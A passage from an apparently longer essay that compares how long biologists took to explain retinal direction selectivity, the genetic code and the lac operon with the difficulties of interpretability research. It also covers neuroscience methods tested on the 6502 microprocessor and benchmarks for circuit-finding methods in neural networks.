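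Whether a mechanism is needed also depends on what the animal is looking at. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, blocked inhibition between amacrine cells. For the starburst cells that respond when light increases, this inhibition was unnecessary for direction selectivity when an object moved across a plain background, but necessary when the background was noisy. Tests with only plain backgrounds would not have revealed its role.

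*Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity* (Matsumoto, Briggman and Yonehara, 2019) presents evidence that the excitatory inputs to another type of ganglion cell are themselves offset in space and differ in timing. *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* refers to "a cornucopia of mechanisms" in starburst dendrites alone.

Researchers were still working on the basic question in June 2026, when *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, by Huang, Taylor and Protti, described the interplay of excitation and inhibition as the "prevailing hypothesis". New tools are also still arriving. *iGABASnFR2 is an improved genetically encoded protein sensor of GABA*, from March 2026, presents a sensor that lets researchers watch GABA release in the retina directly, whereas Euler and colleagues had to rely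 on calcium.

Other researchers have moved on to studying how the brain might use these cells. Paris, Hubert and colleagues (2026) found in *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* that small groups of the cells are together equally sensitive to motion in every direction, although the cells come in four types with four preferred directions.

### The same search in flies

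Insect researchers had Hassenstein and Reichardt's model in 1956, nine years before Barlow and Levick published theirs, but they found the responsible cells later than retina researchers did. This suggests that ideas were not the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues cite two 2013 studies that identified small neurons called T4 and T5 as the likely place where the fly first computes direction. One study used calcium imaging and the other a wiring diagram from electron microscopy, much like the work on the mouse. They came 57 years after the model, while Yoshida's experiment came 36 years after Barlow and Levick's paper.

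The model was also incomplete. In 2018, Gruntman, Romani and Reiser recorded electrically from T4 cells and found that fast excitation and delayed inhibition from a neighboring point could account for the cells' selectivity. This mechanism is closer to the rabbit scheme. Kim and colleagues had already proposed something closer to the insect scheme for the mouse. Researchers in both fields had plausible ideas early on but could not tell which were right without measuring the cells.

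The comparison with flies makes it less likely that mammal researchers were slow merely because they started with the wrong cell. It isn't a fully independent check, though, because researchers in both fields were waiting for the same kinds of microscope.

### Ideas, instruments and labor

Researchers found the wiring 48 years after Barlow and Hill's report. They spent the first two years mostly developing ideas. For the next 39, until the automated electron microscope of 2004, they mainly lacked instruments for silencing, recording and mapping the right cells. They spent the last seven largely on labor, though Briggman and colleagues also had to develop ways of staining the tissue. By this rough count, the lack of instruments accounts for about 80 percent of the delay.

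That is probably an upper limit. Researchers spent some of those 39 years sorting out conflicting evidence, and they might have tested starburst cells earlier if more of them had thought the cells mattered. Still, it was much harder to find out which circuit animals use than to think of circuits that detect direction, which is easy. Students use *RetINaBox*, a teaching device from 2026, to build one by connecting light sensors to a model ganglion cell.

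The length of the whole delay depends on the finishing line:

| Finishing line | Reached | Years since 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| A scheme that explains when the cell fires | 1965 | 2 |
| The cell type that supplies the inhibition | 2001–2002 | 38–39 |
| The wiring between starburst and ganglion cells | 2011 | 48 |
| Direction-selective cells in the primate retina | 2022 | 59 |
| Agreement on what each mechanism contributes | Not yet | At least 63 |

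Kim and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the mechanism had been "elusive for half a century", meaning an explanation in terms of particular cells and connections. The kind of computation the retina performs was already known by 1965. The figure of about sixty years applies to finding direction selectivity in the primate retina, or to settling the remaining disputes.

With full access to a neural network, interpretability researchers would avoid most of the wait for instruments and nearly all of the tracing. But they could still face the problem in the last row. Fifteen years after finding the wiring, biologists are still working out how several overlapping mechanisms produce one simple response, and the wait for better sensors can explain only part of that time. Biologists also had the advantage of knowing from the start what the cell detects, because they could see it fire when they moved a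 spot of light.

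## What made the fast cases fast: the genetic code and the lac operon

Biologists deciphered the genetic code, the table by which cells turn genes into proteins, within 13 years of the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953, and most of the work took only five. During the same period, researchers in Paris explained how a bacterium switches on its genes for digesting milk sugar, though their work looks quick only if we start counting late. Working out the circuit in the retina took several times as long, so it would help to know why these two problems went quickly and whether the same reasons apply to neural networks.

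### Twenty amino acids from four letters

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells build nearly all proteins from 20 kinds. DNA has only four letters, called bases. Pairs of bases could specify at most $4^2 = 16$ amino acids, which is too few, while triplets could specify up to $4^3 = 64$, which is more than enough. The coding problem was to find out which triplets stand for each amino acid and which mark the end of a protein.

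Some people hoped to work out the code by thought alone. According to Stegmann (2016), the physicist George Gamow proposed the first model based on the double helix in October 1953. Amino acids would fit into the spaces between neighboring bases, so each base would help specify more than one amino acid. This scheme allowed exactly 20 combinations (*How the genetic code was cracked*, 2011), but it was wrong. If each triplet shares two bases with the next, four bases determine a pair of neighboring amino acids, so at most $4^4 = 256$ of the 400 possible pairs can occur. In 1957 Sydney Brenner showed that amino acids in known proteins had too many different neighbors for any code of this kind.

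Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, started from a different puzzle. A gene has no spaces between its triplets, so how does a cell know where each one begins? They supposed that only some triplets make sense, and that reading from the wrong position always gives nonsense. AAA cannot make sense under this rule, because AAAAAA contains it in several overlapping positions. The same goes for the other three triplets of identical letters. The remaining 60 fall into groups of three, such as AAC, ACA and CAA. At most one triplet in each group can make sense, since AACAAC contains all three. The largest possible number of amino acids is therefore

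$$\frac{64-4}{3} = 20$$

They found a set of 20 triplets that satisfied the rule, but said little in its favor beyond "it makes a nice problem". The theory turned out to be wrong, hence the title of Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong*. Two quite different theories had produced the right number by coincidence.

### Reading in threes

In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (December 1961), Crick, Barnett and colleagues worked out how cells read the genetic code, though they did not know what any triplet stood for. They studied a virus that infects *E. coli*. If a certain viral gene is broken, the virus cannot grow on one strain of the bacterium, so they could test whether the gene worked by looking for growth.

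They began with a mutant made with proflavin, a chemical that they believed adds or removes a base. A sentence of three-letter words shows what this should do if a cell starts at a fixed point and reads three letters at a time:

| Change | Result, read in threes |
|---|---|
| None | THE FAT CAT SAW ONE DOG |
| One letter added | THE XFA TCA TSA WON EDO G |
| One added, a later one removed | THE XFA TAT SAW ONE DOG |
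| Two added | THE XFA YTC ATS AWO NED OG |
| Three added | THE XFA YTC ZAT SAW ONE DOG |

The researchers collected about 80 mutants and labeled each one plus or minus, depending on which others it could compensate for. They did not know which sign meant an added base. They tested 14 pairs with matching signs, and none worked, as the theory predicted. For 28 pairs with opposite signs, they correctly predicted that 19 would work and that nine would fail because the misread stretch contained an unacceptable triplet. Then they put three mutations of the same sign into one gene, and in all six cases the gene worked again, at least partly. Cells therefore read bases in threes, or conceivably in some multiple of three.

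The experiment also suggested that most triplets code for an amino acid. If 44 of the 64 were nonsense, the chance that a misread stretch of ten triplets contained none of them would be $(20/64)^{10}$, or less than one in 100,000, and the actual stretches could be much longer. The researchers were lucky to choose this gene, because this part of the protein can apparently tolerate several wrong amino acids.

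"General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins" (1961) said the code "may well be solved within a year" if it used triplets and was the same throughout nature. It took about five years, even though the paper was right about nearly everything else.

### Filling in the table

Their optimism came from a discovery a few months earlier. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, which has the letter U where DNA has T. In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) ground up bacteria to get a liquid that could still make protein if they supplied the RNA. They added artificial RNA made only of U's, along with radioactive amino acids that they could detect in the product. For the amino acid phenylalanine, the product's radioactivity rose from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute. It barely increased for seventeen other amino acids, and RNA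 made only of A's or C's did not have this effect on phenylalanine.

A string of U's therefore stood for phenylalanine. This ruled out the comma-free code, in which UUU had to be nonsense. Nirenberg and Matthaei could not tell how many U's made up one code word, but the virus experiments soon suggested three.

Researchers next tried RNA with mixed letters, but the enzyme they used to make it joined the letters in random order. Suppose three quarters of the letters are U and one quarter are G. Then UUU makes up $27/64$ of the triplets, while UUG, UGU and GUU each make up $9/64$. An amino acid that appears about a third as often as phenylalanine probably has one of those three triplets, but this method cannot show which.

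In 1964, Marshall Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way around this. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, will bind the carrier of an amino acid if they have just one matching triplet of RNA. They mixed ribosomes with one kind of triplet and a radioactive amino acid on its carrier, then poured the mixture through a filter that caught ribosomes but let unbound carriers pass. If the filter became radioactive, the triplet and the amino acid matched. Testing every triplet against every amino acid takes $64 \times 20 = 1{,}280$ combinations. Nirenberg's laboratory tracked its results on a four-foot chart made from scraps of graph paper, according to The Scientist.

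Some triplets gave unclear results. BioinformaticsHome's *Deciphering the genetic code* credits Nirenberg's group with 54 of the 64. Har Gobind Khorana helped settle the rest by making RNA with a known sequence. For example, UCUCUC… alternates between the triplets UCU and CUC, and it produced a protein that alternated between serine and leucine. If the filter test matches UCU with serine, CUC must stand for leucine. By 1966, researchers had assigned all 61 triplets that specify amino acids. They already knew two of the three stop signals and confirmed the last in 1967.

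The finished table is somewhat irregular, with six triplets for leucine and only one for tryptophan. Crick (1968) argued that the code grew in stages and then stopped changing, because any later change would have altered many proteins at once. If much of the table is a historical accident, nobody could have derived it from general principles.

### How the lac switch works

*E. coli* uses the enzyme β-galactosidase to split the milk sugar lactose. The gene for this enzyme, *z*, is grouped with two others, one for a protein that brings lactose into the cell and one for another enzyme. The cell copies all three into RNA together. The operator, a short piece of DNA near the start of the group, acts as a switch. A group of genes with a shared switch is called an operon.

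A separate gene, *i*, contains the instructions for a protein called the repressor. When there is no lactose, the repressor sits on the operator and stops the cell from copying the genes. When lactose arrives, the cell turns a little of it into an inducer, a molecule that attaches to the repressor and makes it let go of the DNA.

Biologists found another control between 1968 and 1970. When glucose is scarce, a small molecule called cyclic AMP builds up and attaches to a protein that helps the cell start copying the genes. The bacterium therefore makes large amounts of the enzyme only when it has lactose and lacks glucose, which is a better food.

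### Seventeen years of wrong ideas

In Paris in 1940, Jacques Monod was measuring bacterial growth when he noticed that bacteria given certain pairs of sugars grew, stopped, and then grew again. In *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965), Monod recalls taking this result to the microbiologist André Lwoff, who thought it might have something to do with enzyme adaptation. Monod had never heard of enzyme adaptation, although other biologists had been studying it since about 1900.

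Monod at first suspected that the sugar converted some existing material in the cell into the enzyme. In the 1950s he and his colleagues used radioactive labels to show that cells instead build the enzyme from scratch. But he still assumed that a substance had to fit the enzyme in some way to trigger its production. His own results counted against this. Some substances triggered production even though the enzyme could not break them down, while others that it broke down easily triggered nothing. Monod admits that he kept trying to rescue the idea until 1957.

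The inducer blocks something that blocks the enzyme's production. Monod and Melvin Cohn had discussed this possibility, which they called the "theory of double bluff", but had not taken it very seriously, and Monod was later struck by "how blind I was".

A new kind of experiment changed his mind. Mishra, in *The Genetic Control and Cytoplasmic Expression of 'Inducibility' in the synthesis of B-galactosidase*, dates it to 1957–1959. When bacteria mate, the male injects almost nothing but DNA into the female. Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Monod used this to send working *i* and *z* genes into females that had neither. The females began to make the enzyme almost immediately, without any inducer, but later stopped. Evidently the *z* gene worked at once, but the product of the *i* gene had to build up before it could switch *z* off. The physicist Leo Szilard, visiting Paris, happened to propose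 the same double negative while the three were still interpreting their first results.

Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960), in *L'opéron*, then predicted that some mutants would make the enzyme all the time because the repressor could not act on their operator. They looked for them in bacteria with two working copies of *i*, where a fault in one copy would have no visible effect. They also moved genes around to produce bacteria with different combinations on the chromosome and on an extra piece of DNA. In simplified form, the logic is as follows, where a plus marks a working part, a minus a broken one, and $o^c$ an operator that no longer responds to the repressor:

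| Chromosome | Extra DNA | Working enzyme without inducer? | With inducer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i^+\,o^+\,z^+$ | None | No | Yes |
| $i^-\,o^+\,z^+$ | None | Yes | Yes |
| $i^-\,o^+\,z^+$ | $i^+\,o^+\,z^-$ | No | Yes |
| $i^+\,o^c\,z^+$ | $i^+\,o^+\,z^-$ | Yes | Yes |
| $i^+\,o^c\,z^-$ | $i^+\,o^+\,z^+$ | No | Yes |

In the third row, a working *i* gene restores control over a *z* gene on a different piece of DNA, so the *i* gene must make something that can move through the cell. In the last two rows, a faulty operator affects only the *z* gene on its own piece of DNA, so the operator must be a site and not the source of another moving product. Unlike those in the table, real operator mutants were only partly switched on without inducer.

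### Finding the repressor

Jacob and Monod had inferred that the repressor existed without isolating it. In December 1965, Monod compared himself to a police inspector who finds a corpse with a dagger in its back and knows there is a killer, but not what the killer looks like. RNA had at first seemed the logical candidate for the repressor, because it could recognize DNA by pairing with it. Suzanne Bourgeois and colleagues then found that some mutations in the *i* gene were stop signals, which cut proteins short. When they added a second mutation known to override such signals, the repressor worked again, so it had to be a protein. This argument depended on what other researchers had just learned about the genetic code.

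Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in 1966 by searching bacterial extracts for something that bound a radioactive inducer. It was hard to find because each bacterium contains so few copies. EcoliWiki's *Number of molecules per cell* gives their estimate as 8 to 12 repressors per bacterium, each made of four protein chains. Researchers did not publish the repressor's crystal structure until 1996. *Analysis of In-Vivo LacR-Mediated Gene Repression Based on the Mechanics of DNA Looping* describes the protein as a V-shaped molecule attached to DNA.

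How long all this took depends heavily on the starting date:

| Years from | To the operon model (1960) | To the isolated repressor (1966) | To its structure (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monod's growth curves (1940) | 20 | 26 | 56 |
| A simple test for the enzyme (1950) | 10 | 16 | 46 |
| The mating experiments (1957) | 3 | 9 | 39 |

*Mechanistic aspects of IPTG (isopropylthio-β-galactoside) transport across the cytoplasmic membrane* starts its account with the enzyme test and says that researchers had identified the main components in less than a decade. That is a reasonable measure of how quickly people can work with good tools. But someone forecasting how long it will take to explain a strange new behavior should count from 1940, because they can't know in advance which years later histories will leave out.

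The operon model did not fully explain the growth curves either. In 1996, Toshifumi Inada and colleagues reported that bacteria had similar levels of cyclic AMP whether they were growing on glucose or lactose. They concluded that glucose delays the use of lactose mainly by keeping the inducer out of the cell. If the goal was to explain what Monod saw in 1940, reaching it took about 56 years.

Retina researchers found a good outline faster than Monod did, in two years rather than 20, but they took longer to find the parts. Biologists isolated the repressor six years after the operon model, but took at least 36 years after Barlow and Levick's scheme to find the cell that supplies the inhibition.

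### Why these cases were quick

The genetic code and the lac operon both have short explanations. Each of the code's 64 triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids or "stop", so the whole code contains at most $64 \times \log_2 21 \approx 281$ bits, or about 35 bytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think nobody will find this sort of short, complete explanation for an advanced AI model. The code's small size did not help theorists much, because there are about $10^{84}$ possible codes, but it did help experimenters, who could work out the triplets one at a time. The lac switch also has few parts, yet Monod spent 17 years on it because he was looking for the wrong kind of mechanism. A short explanation probably saves a lot of time only when researchers know roughly what form it will take.

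Tests that were easy to run seem to have mattered in both cases. People had been working on the code for eight years before the experiment with U's, and they finished about five years after it. For the lac operon, the test introduced in 1950 used ONPG, a colorless substance that turns yellow when β-galactosidase splits it, so anyone could measure the enzyme from the color. Still, Monod had this test for about seven years before he gave up his mistaken hypothesis. He could use it to measure how much enzyme the cells made, but he needed the mating experiments to find out what controlled the amount.

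Researchers could also search through enormous numbers of organisms. Some of Jacob and colleagues' mutants regained the ability to use lactose only about once in 10 million to 100 million cells. But a milliliter of bacterial culture can contain a billion cells, and if lactose is the only food, the few that have recovered will grow into visible colonies. The virus experiments also relied on this kind of selection, which nobody can do with mouse retinas. Selection wasn't always necessary, since Nirenberg and Khorana filled in most of the code in test tubes without it. It also doesn't guarantee fast progress, because biologists can select bacteria just as easily when studying genes whose functions are still unknown.

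It also helped that *E. coli* has only one gene for the lac repressor, *i*. If it had had another gene that did the same job, a mutant without *i* would have looked normal, just as redundant genes looked unnecessary to the designers of the minimal cell.

Nearly all life uses the same genetic code, which let researchers combine evidence from different organisms. Nirenberg and Matthaei's bacterial extract made much more protein when they added RNA from a tobacco virus, and Crick and colleagues could use results from that virus and from human hemoglobin. But in *Ode to the Code*, Hayes mentions slightly different codes in certain protozoa, bacteria and parts of cells, and the bacteria from which JCVI made its minimal cell read one of the usual stop signals as tryptophan. Researchers worked out the lac operon almost entirely in one species, and similar regulatory patterns turned up elsewhere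 later, so a universal mechanism cannot explain their progress. They benefited instead from studying the same few genes for years.

We can't determine from these comparisons how much each condition contributed, since two cases are too few and biologists remember them partly because they succeeded. The genetic code may also be a poor guide to how long interpretability will take, because its closest counterpart in a language model is probably the table that assigns a number to each word or piece of a word, which developers have from the start. The lac operon is a better comparison for the work that remains, including the years biologists spent on a wrong idea. If Cammarata is right that researchers mistook fairly readable networks for tangled ones, a wrong idea has already delayed interpretability too.

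## Whether good data and standard methods are enough: experiments on a microprocessor

Monod could measure his enzyme easily for about seven years before he worked out how the cell controls it, so good measurements do not always lead to a good explanation. Nobody had complete data on the worm or the retina, so it is hard to say how well biologists' usual methods would have worked with it. One way to find out is to try such methods on a machine that people already understand.

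### A broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, in which cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but he felt that "the more facts we learn the less we understand". In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

The biologists would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and color, and remove them one at a time. Someone would discover that removing a long extendable rod stops the music, and name the rod the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find that some radios need a graphite object instead. The two laboratories would argue until someone found a switch that determines which part the radio needs. An engineer would presumably recognize the rod and the graphite object as antennas for different wavebands.

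Once the biologists had cataloged every part and connection, they could replace a part that had visibly burned out. But they probably could not repair a radio whose adjustable parts were out of tune, because the settings don't change how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik thinks engineers do better because they have a formal language. Their diagrams use standard symbols and give quantities, so any engineer can recognize an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it does.

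Lazebnik's radio example is a thought experiment, so it cannot show that biologists would fail. He also admits that the radio stayed broken partly because he had lost its circuit diagram, and even engineers often rely on design documents.

### Three video games as behaviors

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. In the simulation, they could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them.

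The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow to play and had no working controls, so they mostly watched the chip start the games.

They knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. The standard methods of neuroscience revealed little of this:

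| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types, some with real roles such as storing a bit | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain the computation |
| Tuning curves, which relate a transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples directly controls brightness |
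| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the group | Brains show the same pattern, but it says little about what either system computes |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Some real influences | It also suggested false ones and missed others |
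| Dimension reduction | Six patterns of activity, some of which matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal, $x$, helps to predict another signal, $y$. The researcher fits

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i x_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

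and checks whether the predictions are better than those from $y$'s own past. Suppose a third signal reaches $x$ immediately and $y$ one step later. Then $x$ predicts $y$ without affecting it. Jonas and Kording used a version that allows for the other regions they recorded, but it still missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. The accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic, and it certainly affects the others.

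To reduce the dimensions of the data, the researchers looked for six patterns that together reproduced most of the activity, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. This comparison let them recognize the clock. Someone without this knowledge would have seen a regular pulse and had to guess what it was for.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording also damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

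It is tempting to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". But the chip's designers did not build any part of it for a particular game. Suppose a fault makes the adder lose the 1 that it should carry from the lowest binary digit:

| Sum | In binary | Correct result | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 01 + 10 | 11 (3) | 11 (3) |
| 1 + 3 | 01 + 11 | 100 (4) | 10 (2) |

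With one faulty transistor, a game that adds 1 and 3 while starting up might fail, while a game that adds only 1 and 2 would run normally. The transistor would seem to belong to the first game, although it carries digits in any program. The same fault might stop a fourth game. Some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors could also matter after a game shows its first picture.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confusing causal relevance with causal role. Breaking a part can show that a behavior depends on it, but several accounts of what the part does may predict the same result. The paper finds this problem in both neuroscience and interpretability. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers.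 The sudden silencing seems to upset other circuits that can work without the region once they have adjusted. Language models can also compensate for ablated parts, to a degree that varies with the input.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a part is thought to perform, then deriving predictions that other explanations would not make. If the faulty transistor handles carrying, 1 + 3 should go wrong in every program and 1 + 2 in none. If the transistor is instead specific to Donkey Kong, other programs should still add 1 and 3 correctly. Swapping Texas for California was a test of this kind because the researchers predicted a particular new answer, not just that the old one would disappear.

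### How volunteers recovered the circuit

Jonas and Kording got their wiring diagram from Visual 6502, a project by three enthusiasts. The chip's designer no longer knew where the original drawing was. According to Archaeology Magazine, Greg James dissolved the chip's plastic case in hot sulfuric acid and photographed the surface. He then removed the metal and the wiring beneath it with other acids, taking another photograph after each step. He traced the photographs, and Barry and Brian Silverman turned the tracing into a list of connections and a working simulation.

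*Visual 6502 Processor Simulation* (2010) puts the number of physical components in the 6502 at about 20,000. According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, the chip took James six weeks of spare time, though the simulation took the Silvermans many months. The team had spent about two months trying to trace the photographs automatically, but correcting the computer's mistakes was more work than tracing the shapes by hand. James, Silverman and Silverman report in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* that the model was correct as soon as the tracing was finished.

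They were fast partly because they already knew how a transistor behaves and how manufacturers build chips in layers, and because James had found an incomplete circuit diagram to start from. NESdev Wiki's *MOS 6502* also lists an earlier attempt to reverse engineer the chip and several guides to its instructions. A biologist tracing neurons knows much less about what each one does with its inputs.

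But the volunteers mainly recovered the circuit rather than explaining how it works. According to Visual6502, many people understand the chip's instructions, but "almost no one, apart from the original designers", understands how the physical chip carries them out. Another enthusiast loaded the list of connections into a programmable chip, attached it to an Atari and played games on it. Like running a copy of a neural network, this required no understanding of how the circuit works.

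Jonas and Kording, by contrast, say that people understand the 6502 at every level. Both statements can be true, because engineers know what registers and adders do and where they are on the chip, even if few could follow one instruction through all the transistors. That general knowledge would also have helped a neuroscientist. Jonas and Kording point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

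### Whether a chip is a fair test

Neuroscientists disagreed about the experiment. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop, some people said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip runs many programs on fixed hardware, whereas a brain has a lot of redundancy and its connections change as it learns.

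The 6502 also carries out its instructions one after another, in time with a clock, while huge numbers of neurons work at once. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are different and warn against generalizing too far, but they note that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It behaves the same way every time, and the researchers could measure all of it. Redundancy would only make the effects of damage harder to interpret, as it did for the designers of the minimal cell.

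The choice of behaviors is harder to defend. Starting up each of the three games involves many computations at once, so breaking a transistor reveals little about which computation it serves. Jonas and Kording agree that damaging transistors would be far more informative if they could control exactly which instructions the chip was running. They say neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is very hard to get an animal to use only one aspect of its brain. Interpretability researchers are better off here, since they can change one word of a prompt and leave the rest alone.

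They also left out some methods. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests controlling the inputs of a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same for a few transistors at a time to identify logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders. This would probably work on a chip, but Benster doubts it would work as well on a brain, because nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules in the same way.

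A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects that the same methods have had successes in brains. Researchers have found neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, erased particular memories in animals, and predicted where an animal will go next. The essay argues that the chip differs because engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so a transistor's activity has little to do with what is on the screen. Learning adjusts a brain or a neural network gradually and as a whole, which seems to tie its parts more closely to the outside world. That would explain why researchers using similar methods on language models find many more interpretable parts than Jonas and Kording found in the chip.

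This is plausible, but the author presents it as a guess. The successes are also mostly cases of prediction and control, and the author agrees that nobody can explain a brain or a language model as precisely as an engine. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the chip result to AI systems anyway, and concludes that a theory of how structure produces function is missing. The experiment shows that popular methods can fail even with complete data, but it is weak evidence that they will fail on a trained network. Testing the methods on neural networks would give better evidence.

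### Neural networks with known answers

Researchers usually don't know the true circuit in a trained network, so to test a method they build networks whose circuits they do know. One tool for this, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models. The resulting network follows the program by design, but unlike in a trained network, most of its weights are zero and none of its features overlap in superposition. A method might therefore do well on it and badly on a trained network, or the reverse.

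Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) made more realistic networks by training them to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. Then they ran both on one input, replaced the value of a step and of its assigned part with their values for another input, and trained the network to give the same output as the program. They also replaced the values of parts with no assigned step, and penalized the network if its output changed.

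Without the penalty, a network can pass the test even if parts outside the intended circuit affect its output. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and one part of the network is supposed to do the whole computation. The network could give the right answer every time, and respond correctly when researchers intervene on that part, while other parts also contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues found influential parts outside the intended circuit in some of the networks they trained without the penalty.

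Researchers built 86 networks with known circuits and used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits. One method, ACDC, tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal makes enough difference. It clearly beat another method that learns which whole components to keep, although an earlier comparison without such networks had been much less conclusive. A fast method that estimates the effect of each connection did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC. Testing on networks with known circuits therefore lets researchers discard weak methods sooner.

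*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included a similar network in a larger benchmark. The network's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Each method ranked the network's connections by importance. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

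For ordinary models, where nobody knew the true circuit, they measured how closely circuits of different sizes matched the model's behavior. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, the distance from the model is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

where 0 is best. Some results for the same kind of sentence were:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
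|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection separately and measuring the exact effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Best method on the known circuit, which estimates the effects | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The exact method matched GPT-2's behavior almost perfectly, but on the network with a known circuit it did worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the method is slow and they gave it fewer examples. The method also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination, just as single-gene tests missed redundant genes. The two columns come from different networks, so they do not prove the circuit found in GPT-2 is wrong, but they are a good reason not to accept a circuit merely because it reproduces the behavior.

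*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition with eight new methods for finding circuits, several of which improved on earlier scores for ordinary models. The competition did not settle the matter, because no entry in the paper's table has a score on the known circuit, so 0.81 remained the best. One new method did especially well on a measure that rewards circuits for favoring the correct answer, scoring 2.43 on GPT-2. A circuit that always matched the model would score 1, so this method's circuits favored the correct answer more than twice as strongly, on average, as the model itself. Such circuits could help someone improve a model, but they do not accurately represent what the model does.

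After finding the right connections, researchers still have to work out what those connections compute. Mueller and colleagues separately tested how well methods find specific variables inside models. For example, they took the sum 17 + 25 and replaced the activations that supposedly represented "carry the one" with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If they had found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Their best method overall produced the predicted answer in at most 65 percent of such tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 35 percent on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. For the variable that represents the answer to a multiple-choice science question, it reached 99 percent on Llama and 94 percent on Gemma.

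The low scores for carrying could mean that the method failed, or that the models don't add the way people learn to at school. Nobody had built these models to carry digits, so there was no known answer to check against. In the same tests, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons, which fits Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several scores separately because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists shared tests with known circuits as future work. It also leaves open whether there is always one objectively correct explanation.

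### What score would be good enough

An AUROC of 0.81 can still leave many false connections ranked above the true ones, because most connections in a network are not part of any given circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and 20 of them form the circuit. On average, a true connection would rank below 19 percent of the 980 connections outside the circuit, or about 186 of them. The AUROC would have to be about 0.998 to reduce that number to two.

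The pessimistic reading of the chip experiment is that standard methods would fail even with perfect data. That reading would be much less convincing if researchers could pass a test on dozens of realistic networks whose builders kept the answers secret. They would have to find at least 90 percent of the true connections, with no more than 10 percent of the reported ones being false, say what each part computes, and correctly predict the results of at least 90 percent of new interventions. The 90 percent threshold is a judgment, and some safety tools could be useful well below it, but explaining a whole model requires combining many findings. If an explanation depends on ten independent findings, each 90 percent likely to be right, there is only about a 35 percent chance that all ten are right.

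The networks would also have to be harder to reverse engineer. Those in InterpBench each perform a single task, so they have too few features to show superposition, and their builders trained them to keep the computation inside assigned parts. If researchers reached 90 percent only on networks like these, the pessimists could still reasonably reply that ordinary training produces messier networks.

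## What full access and cheap intervention have bought in neural networks

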